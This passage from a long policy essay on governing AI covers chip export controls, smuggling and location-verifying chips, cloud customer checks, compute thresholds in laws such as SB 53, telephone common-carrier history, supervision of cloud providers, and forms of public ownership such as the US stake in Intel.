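By then the administration had loosened the rules for some chips. Until January 2026, officials refused licences by default for sales to China of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. For example, the exporter must show that the chips it exports will have no more than half the total capacity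 of those it ships to American customers. The limit therefore rises as American customers buy more chips.

The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. According to Morrison Foerster, there is an exception for customers with American headquarters if the seller reports the transaction.

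A licence requirement can stop a large, open sale before delivery. It also gives officials a record of the declared buyer, but not of where the chips go next.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, data-centre owners and cloud companies, and at each resale someone can lie about the final customer.

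Much of the senators' questioning of Jensen Huang was about Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its sites. Huang said Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but he testified that he believed it had not diverted any chips. The senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denied giving her confidential information.

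Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. The wording matters because many export offences depend on what the seller knew, and the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can break the law without being sure that a buyer is a smuggler. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December.

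Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were H100s or similar, 140,000 chips would exceed the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100 equivalents, but would be only about 1 per cent of the world's capacity in January 2026. Smuggling on that scale could supply one or two serious developers, but not a whole country's AI industry.

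### The government's share of Nvidia's China sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China in return for export licences. The legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for licence applications. For chips such as the H200, the government now takes 25 per cent, according to Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. The administration arranged to collect this money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, so it is formally a tax on imports.

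The payment does not help detect violations and prevents very few sales. It raises the price of each chip, but Chinese developers are short of compute and many would pay, although their government has discouraged them from buying. Smugglers avoid the payment, so the higher legal price makes smuggled chips more attractive. The government also earns income from sales that its licensing officials are supposed to restrict. Supporters can reply that if a sale is safe enough to allow, taxpayers may as well benefit. That is reasonable as long as officials judge safety before considering the income, but the public cannot easily tell whether they did.

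### Chips that report their location

A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away.

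The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that the company had already deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps detect smuggling. When Nvidia described software of this kind in December 2025, installation was optional, so smugglers would presumably not install it.

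A smuggler could evade even a compulsory system by keeping the chips off the internet, or by extracting the key from one chip and using it to respond from somewhere else. But if several thousand chips sold to one company stopped responding in the same week, inspectors would know where to go first. Nvidia had to rely on its impressions of the boxes at Megaspeed, and even a simple list of which chips had responded from Singapore would have been better evidence.

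Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger mechanisms, such as chips that officials could disable remotely or that need several parties' approval for a large training run. These mechanisms could stop misuse, not just detect it, but they would also be an obvious target for hackers. Foreign buyers would also have good reason to avoid chips that another government can turn off.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

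Renting chips abroad gives Chinese companies an alternative to smuggling them. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This was generally legal until November because the Commerce Department has long held that remote use is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says that the November rule narrows this position without abandoning it.

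Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take five to ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far too low for training a frontier model, presumably by design.

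Data centres that already provide more than this limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres linked to work as a unit. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated operators. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for running one, because each customer's request can go to a different site.

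The rule's effectiveness depends on how well data centres know their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyber attacks. It had not finalised this proposal when President Biden left office. The narrower January 2026 rule on H200s requires a description of the buyer's own customer checks and a list of remote users in China and certain other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot enforce their existing policies, or learn how companies get round them, without some scheme of this kind.

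Customer checks show who is paying and how much compute they use, but not what they are computing. Criminals still open bank accounts through shell companies, even though banks have checked their customers for decades. Cloud providers have an advantage over banks because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, and an order that large from a new customer is hard to overlook.

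### Land, power and permits

Governments also control where developers can build data centres. On US federal land, the government can write security or energy conditions into the lease. An order by President Biden in January 2025 offered federal sites to builders who met conditions that included supplying enough clean power. President Trump replaced it in July with an order that mainly aimed to speed up permits. Most data centres stand on private land, where local planners and power companies have more influence than federal officials.

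Permit applications are a good way to detect data centre construction because they are often public and show how much power a site will need. The permitting process can also delay a project by months or years. Permits are much less useful for controlling AI, because they do not specify which models will run in the building. Once a site is operating, officials who object to its use normally have no planning rule they can use to stop it.

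Builders can avoid a slow authority by moving to another state or country, or by generating their own electricity. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines without air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment, before the county approved 15 of them in July 2025. Governments may eventually gain more direct control through the power supply. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. Although the law is meant to prevent blackouts, it shows that a state can require a data centre to be able to shut down on order.

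### Training thresholds

Laws such as SB 53 use compute in another way, as a test of which models need oversight. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that are active for each piece of text and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts it. A model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the limit of 10^26 in California and New York.

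Each year developers can build more capable models without reaching the American limit of 10^26 operations, because they find ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 2 × 10^25 a year later, which is below the American limit but still above the European Union's 10^25. After another year it would take about 3 × 10^24, below both limits.

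Anthropic has confirmed that this problem occurs in practice. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the training compute, so a regulator who relied on public estimates would have done the same. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under SB 53 because of its larger models, but the law's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to a model below the 10^26 limit, however capable it was.

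Legislators could lower the compute limit every year, but the law would then cover a growing number of ordinary models. They could instead require tests of what models can do, as the NSA does for cyber abilities, although testing takes longer than calculating compute and developers may dispute the results. A low compute limit could still help decide which models to test. SB 53 already requires a state agency to consider each year whether the law's definitions need updating, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law.

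### Whether chip controls slow China or spur it on

Critics say Chinese developers have learned to manage without American chips because of the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip shortage to the rise of open models that need less compute, and reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Huang has long argued that if Nvidia cannot sell to China, Huawei will take its customers there and eventually compete with Nvidia elsewhere.

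Defenders of the controls point to how little hardware China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI also estimates that Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, less than a fifth of the figure for Colossus 2. It describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers who can get Western chips to prefer them for several more years.

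Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these hardware figures suggest. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security.

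Critics can fairly call a lag of a few months a small result for four years of controls, but nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them, and the comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released. Chinese developers can also catch up by training on the outputs of American models, which chip controls do not prevent. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of an American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

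The controls probably limit how much AI China can run more than they limit the quality of its best model. A country with less compute can still train one excellent model by concentrating its chips, but it can run fewer copies for businesses, soldiers or researchers. This matters more as developers put thousands of AI agents to work on one problem. It is also why the decision on H200s matters so much. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of them to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

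## Duties placed on telephone and cloud companies

Governments have often left essential networks in private ownership but imposed public duties on the owners. The best-known example is the common carrier, a company that must by law serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. American telephone companies have had this status since 1910. European and British regulators now place different duties on the cloud companies that run many AI models.

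### The Kingsbury Commitment

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries made up the Bell System, which had few competitors until its main patents expired in the 1890s. By 1902 more than half of American towns with over 5,000 people had competing telephone companies, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). Prices fell, and the number of telephones grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 6 per cent. By 1907 AT&T had only about half the market. Its new president, Theodore Vail, began buying competitors and dropped the company's long opposition to government regulation of its prices.

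The Justice Department challenged these purchases under antitrust law. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, settled the case by promising that the company would stop buying direct competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. AT&T kept everything else it had bought. Many historians consider the Kingsbury Commitment ineffective, but Janson and Yoo argue that it slowed consolidation more than those historians believe. It also helped AT&T stay private by distracting President Wilson from a plan by his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, to put the network under the Post Office. Like the September accord, the commitment was a negotiated promise, but the government could return to its antitrust case if AT&T broke it.

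### Federal operation in 1918 and 1919

Burleson got his chance in July 1918, during the First World War, when Congress let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems until the war ended. Supporters of the law warned of spies and a strike by telegraph workers. Wilson had suggested he would use the power only if workers went on strike, but he used it six days after signing the law.

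The Post Office had no staff who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' employees to carry on as before. From January 1919 a board made up only of industry executives was in charge. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend and took on the financial risk. Burleson also told competing companies to merge and approved 34 mergers, although the same administration had stopped AT&T from buying its competitors less than five years earlier.

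The public had expected lower prices from an owner that did not need a profit. Burleson instead introduced an installation charge, which AT&T had wanted for years, and raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent. These and an increase in local rates came to about $50 million. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid the companies about $13 million. Wages had risen by about half during the war and the price of copper had doubled at one point, so government ownership was not the only cause.

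By the summer of 1919, almost nobody but Burleson wanted government control to continue. Customers resented the higher rates, and state regulators had lost their power over local prices. The unions found the government a harder opponent than the companies, and operators in New England had gone on strike in April. The law had tied the takeover to the war, and Congress returned the network at the end of July.

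Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined and the service needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. Officials who took over a developer would probably have to leave its existing staff in charge, as Burleson did.

### The Communications Act of 1934

The Communications Act set up the FCC and is still the basis of American telephone law. Carriers must provide service "upon reasonable request", charge just and reasonable prices, and not discriminate unreasonably between customers. They also need the FCC's permission to discontinue a service.

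Under Section 706, if the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the government may close or take control of wire communication facilities, and must pay the owners fair compensation. It may do the same to radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. The president could probably use this section to control the cables that connect a data centre to its users. The legal argument for seizing a model would be much weaker, because running a model is not transmitting a message, and the steel seizure case makes courts wary of presidents who claim more power than a statute gives them.

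The FCC could not impose common-carrier duties on AI developers under the current Act, so Congress would have to write a new law. The Act separates telecommunications, which carry a customer's message unchanged, from "information services", which generate or process information. In January 2025 a federal appeals court classified even broadband internet access as an information service, so a chatbot would almost certainly be one too.

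### The opening of Bell's patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. The department argued that AT&T shut out competitors by buying equipment only from Western Electric and refusing to license its patents. The Defense Department lobbied against the split because it relied on AT&T for military work. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, left the company intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

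The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. Over five years, these citations rose 17 per cent relative to citations of comparable patents. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6 per cent among large, older companies. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. The extra citations had faded by about 1961, roughly when Bell's patents expired.

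None of this increase was in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell to. A later antitrust case broke up the Bell System in 1984. Telecommunications patenting by American inventors then rose by 19 per cent, because of companies unrelated to Bell.

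### Lawful interception and Salt Typhoon

In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act because digital networks were making wiretaps harder. The act requires carriers to design their systems so that they can isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to investigators who have a court order. In 2005 the FCC extended this duty to broadband and many internet telephone services.

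Interception systems built for the police are also useful to spies. In 2004 and 2005 intruders secretly activated the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's network and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large telephone companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had copied call records and some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. China could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

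The interception duty contributed to the breach by creating a system that held some of the most sensitive information on the network, which the companies had not protected well enough. The hackers also exploited badly maintained network equipment, and would have wanted the call records even without the duty. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 Act also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Under new leadership, it withdrew that ruling in November.

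### Security approval and multiple cloud suppliers

The American government regulates cloud companies largely through what it buys. A cloud service that handles federal data normally needs approval under FedRAMP, a programme that began in 2011 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. An independent assessor checks the service against a standard list of security controls, such as limits on who can log in and plans for recovering from a failure. The middle of the programme's three levels has more than 300 controls. Once one agency has approved the service, others can reuse the assessment, and the company must keep scanning for flaws and reporting them. Approval has often taken more than a year and can cost over a million dollars, which favours large companies. In 2025 the programme started a faster, more automated process and gave AI chat services priority.

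FedRAMP can establish whether outsiders could easily steal an agency's prompts, but it was not designed to detect whether a model gives bad advice or contains a hidden trigger. Security approval can also miss problems in ordinary cloud services. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to evaluate their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days.

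The Pentagon wanted a single company to run its main cloud. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft a contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the decision. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, before Microsoft had done much work under it. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion. The four companies compete for individual orders.

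Having several suppliers protects the buyer if one fails or raises its prices. It also gives a losing bidder less reason to sue. But software written for Amazon's cloud may need a lot of work before it runs on Google's, so a contract with four companies does not by itself let the Pentagon leave any of them quickly.

### Supervision of critical technology providers

Bank regulators became interested in cloud companies because a single failure could affect many banks at once. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 outage that disrupted many financial firms. Each bank may have chosen its provider for sensible reasons, but no bank could see or control how many others had chosen the same one.

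The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. The others were Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Digital Realty's InterXion, Equinix, FIS, Kyndryl and NTT Data.

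DORA has four criteria for designation:

- how much harm a large failure at the provider would do to financial services;
- how important the institutions that rely on it are;
- whether they use it for critical functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

To decide which technology providers were critical, supervisors began with the registers in which banks and insurers must list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assessed each provider and let those they considered critical respond before the final decision.

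Each designated company has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. A company that does not cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer can recommend changes but cannot order them. If the company refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This power is severe, but regulators would hesitate to use it against a cloud company that hundreds of banks rely on.

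According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that relying on a few cloud providers could threaten financial stability. Parliament created powers to supervise such providers in 2023, and supervision of the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026. The Treasury may designate a provider for supervision only if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it.

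Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. British regulators can also order a provider to do something or stop doing it, which their European counterparts cannot. But their oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms, according to FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Designation is not a licence, and banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. Many of these companies answer to both British and European regulators, who agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their work (Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026)).

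American regulators have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, federal agencies proposed closer oversight of the companies that run banks' core systems, partly because these companies often tell banks too little (Campbell 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). New York's financial regulator asked firms to identify where several critical functions depend on one provider (Pape 2026, *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*). These dependencies will become harder to find as banks use more AI. A bank could buy its fraud detection, customer service and coding tools from three companies and later learn that all three tools run on the same model.

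### Serving all comers

A common-carrier duty would stop a developer from restricting access to its model to harm competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Under telephone law, a carrier that treated a customer this way would have had to show that its reasons were reasonable. A similar rule for AI could require developers to publish their prices and conditions and apply them equally to similar customers.

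An equal-access duty works badly when a customer is dangerous. A telephone company only carries a criminal's words, but a model might write the criminal's attack program. A law could let developers refuse risky requests if they applied the same rules to everyone, but the risk often depends on who is asking. A security engineer at a power company and a criminal may send identical requests for help finding a flaw, and a developer that must treat them alike has to help both or refuse both. Trusted-partner schemes like the one for GPT-5.6 deal with this by treating customers differently, so a strict equal-access rule would have prohibited the arrangement officials wanted.

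Common carriage would also have favoured the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. A telephone company cannot refuse to connect an army's lawful calls because it objects to the operation being discussed. If the same principle had applied to Claude, Anthropic would have had trouble defending its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons wherever those uses were legal.

### Staying available

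Much of what supervisors ask of cloud companies would also suit hosted AI models. A developer could test its recovery from outages, report serious failures and give customers time to prepare before it retires a model. Anthropic already promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring its public models. A legal duty would prevent a developer from shortening that period if it ran out of compute.

*Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned after the June shutdown with a new safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Under an ordinary measure of uptime, this would count as normal service, even if a bank's security team received a weaker answer than it needed. A better standard would require the developer to tell customers which model answered.

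Backup copies of an AI model also protect less than backups do in ordinary cloud computing. They help if a data centre burns down, but every copy has the same weaknesses, and an order like the Commerce Department's in June applies to all of them. A developer must be free to withdraw a model quickly if it proves dangerous. If the developer needed permission first, as a telephone company does before ending a service, people could be hurt while officials considered the request. Banks and utilities therefore need a plan for losing a model overnight, whatever duties its developer has.

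### Allowing inspection

A lead overseer's powers under DORA could be applied to AI developers fairly easily. Officials could visit the company, read its records and interview its engineers without an invitation, which METR relied on at Anthropic. They would need more technical knowledge than most financial supervisors have. Their remit would also have to extend beyond reliability, because a model that runs reliably can still help someone design a weapon.

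The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) may already cover some AI developers. A hosted model that banks use regularly probably counts as a technology service under the law. Supervisors update their list of critical providers every year, and they could add OpenAI or Anthropic if enough important banks came to depend on its models. They would then check whether the service was resilient and leave other dangers to the EU's AI Office.

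Salt Typhoon is a reason to be careful about how inspectors get access to AI developers' systems. If the law required developers to build a permanent channel for officials to read users' conversations or examine model weights, foreign spies would try to use it too. Inspections on the company's premises are slower, but they don't require a permanent channel.

### Making switching possible

The EU has done the most to help cloud customers leave their providers. Under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, providers can require no more than two months' notice and must help move the customer's data. From January 2027, they may not charge for switching. The Act probably covers models that customers use over the internet, though regulators have yet to work out the details.

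Moving data is the easier part of changing models. Developers offer similar interfaces, so a programmer can often connect a new model in an afternoon. But two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so a hospital or an army would have to test the whole system again. A customer who has paid to adapt a model can take the training examples elsewhere, but the adapted weights normally stay with the developer. The law could require developers to hand over those examples and keep the old model running during the change, but buyers would gain more from regularly testing a second model before they need it.

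Governments could also copy the 1956 decree and make a dominant developer share its technology. Bell's patents were already public, but most of the valuable knowledge in AI is secret, and publishing weights would carry risks that licensing a patent did not. The Bell case also suggests that sharing technology achieves little if the dominant company still controls access to customers. A start-up with an excellent model might struggle if the big cloud companies promoted their own models, or those of developers they had invested in.

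### AI as a public utility

Supporters of utility regulation argue that the public increasingly relies on AI, that very few companies can afford to build frontier models, and that these companies could exploit their position. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying rules from utility law to AI, including equal treatment of customers and limits on owning several layers of the supply chain. Utility rules also give small businesses rights that they could not negotiate on their own.

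The telephone industry's history partly supports the objection that large companies end up capturing their regulators. Vail accepted rate regulation as AT&T turned from competing with its rivals to buying them. Burleson, who was supposed to control AT&T, made Vail his confidential adviser and called him "a warm and true friend". AI developers have similar opportunities because officials depend on them for expertise.

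Regulation can also protect an incumbent from new competitors. In 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T against the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep conversations private. A court overruled the FCC the following year, but the manufacturer had been fighting since the 1940s. AI start-ups could face similar delays if they needed approval for their prices or each new service. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the duties only to the largest companies, as California does with most of SB 53.

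Janson and Yoo think that common carriage suits industries such as water and natural gas, where the technology hardly changes and market shares are stable. They also doubt that the early telephone network was a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Figures from 1916 show that the cost per telephone rose as a company served more customers, because human operators had to connect the calls. Officials who believed that monopoly was inevitable helped to create one. Officials could easily repeat that mistake with AI, where the leading models change every few months and several companies compete to make them.

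Cloud computing is a better candidate for utility duties. Its basic product, an hour of processing on a given chip, is easy to define and similar across providers. Three companies have led the market for years, and newcomers need enormous capital. A cloud company could also be required to treat the developers that rent its machines equally without having to answer dangerous requests from the public. It would still need the right to refuse a customer it had good reason to think was a criminal.

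## Public ownership of AI companies and computing

A government that finds utility duties too weak could buy the company or take it. Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership, temporarily or for good. In 2026 people used the word for several arrangements that give a government very different amounts of control:

- Full nationalisation: the state owns the whole company. It can replace the managers and decide what the models may do and who gets them, provided that enough of the staff stay.
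- Minority share: the state owns some of the stock. It gets part of any profit and whatever votes or board seats it negotiated, which may be none.
- Special share: the state holds a single share, often called a golden share, that lets it veto certain decisions. It can stop a sale or a factory closure but cannot run the business.
- Contractor-run plant: the state owns the site and what it produces, and pays a company to operate it. It sets the work and can change contractors, but relies on their skill.
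- Public computing service: the state owns machines alongside private ones and chooses who uses them. This gives it no say over private developers.

### The Intel stake

The United States became a part-owner of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the Commerce Department agreed to pay the company $8.87 billion in return for up to 433.3 million new shares, about 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. Of this money, $5.70 billion was the rest of a grant for factories, and $3.17 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces. Intel had already won all of this money as grants, so it gained mainly faster payment.

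The government owns about a tenth of Intel but gave up most of the influence that such a stake usually brings. According to Intel's press release, it has no board seat and no special right to information. It must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, with a few exceptions, such as proposals that would harm the company's relationship with the government. Intel warned investors that this would reduce the influence of its other shareholders, because the board can count on the government's support in almost any vote.

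The share deal also released Intel from most of its duties under its original grant agreement, which paid out as the company reached construction and production milestones. The government probably had more say over Intel's factories when it was giving the company grants. The main remaining term that affects a business decision concerns the foundry division, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's ownership of that division falls below 51 per cent within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. That would dilute other shareholders' holdings, so the term discourages a sale but doesn't forbid it.

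Officials did influence Intel, but through pressure that didn't depend on owning shares. In early August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) relays a WIRED report on court documents about what followed. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and said he could not predict the consequences of a refusal. The board's minutes record that the proposed terms were not attractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, a shareholder who sued in April 2026, says the directors gave in to extortion. Intel says the board negotiated and won the immediate release of the grants. A federal court in Delaware is due to hear the case on 10 December.

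The government's stake in Intel has made money, at least on paper. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. Even the lower figure is 2.75 times what the government paid. Both figures may be too high, because the government receives 158.7 million of the shares only as it pays Intel the Secure Enclave money.

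The government has more control over US Steel, although its share there pays no dividend. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government took a special share that lets the president veto a headquarters move, some plant closures and several other decisions. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois, but dropped the plan after the Commerce Secretary objected. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials block a foreign takeover or a transfer of weights abroad. It would not have helped Hegseth much in his dispute with Anthropic, because a veto only blocks changes and he wanted Anthropic to drop two limits it already had.

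### Contractor-run plants and the nuclear monopoly

In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US Army owned the plants and paid companies to run them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, while Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Because the government owned Hanford, it kept the plant when DuPont left in 1946 and General Electric took over.

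The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into a state monopoly under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Companies could work for the commission but could not own a power reactor. The monopoly gave the state firm control of the bomb but did much less to develop nuclear electricity. In 1954, the year the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid, Congress let American companies own reactors under licence.

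The government opened the nuclear industry gradually. It owned the fuel and leased it to companies until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. Investors also worried that one accident could ruin them, so in 1957 Congress capped the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of public money towards any damage. This let the companies keep the profits while the public bore much of the risk of a major accident.

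Nuclear officials could allow private companies into the industry because they could still keep track of the uranium. Model weights can't be tracked in the same way, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The state also paid for Hanford before any private nuclear industry existed, whereas private AI developers already have buildings, staff and customers. Government ownership with a contractor running the site would therefore suit a new government data centre better than an existing company. The Energy Department still uses this arrangement at Los Alamos and its other weapons laboratories.

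### Comsat and Intelsat

Congress chose mostly private ownership for communications satellites. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a company to represent the United States in a worldwide network. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its first shares, and the public bought the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, and the Federal Communications Commission regulated the company.

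In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat to own the satellites. Members invested according to how much they expected to use the network. Comsat began with about 61 per cent and managed the system, so the United States could block any decision. Other countries accepted this partly because the first agreement was temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's share to its actual use, limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board, and phased out Comsat's role as manager.

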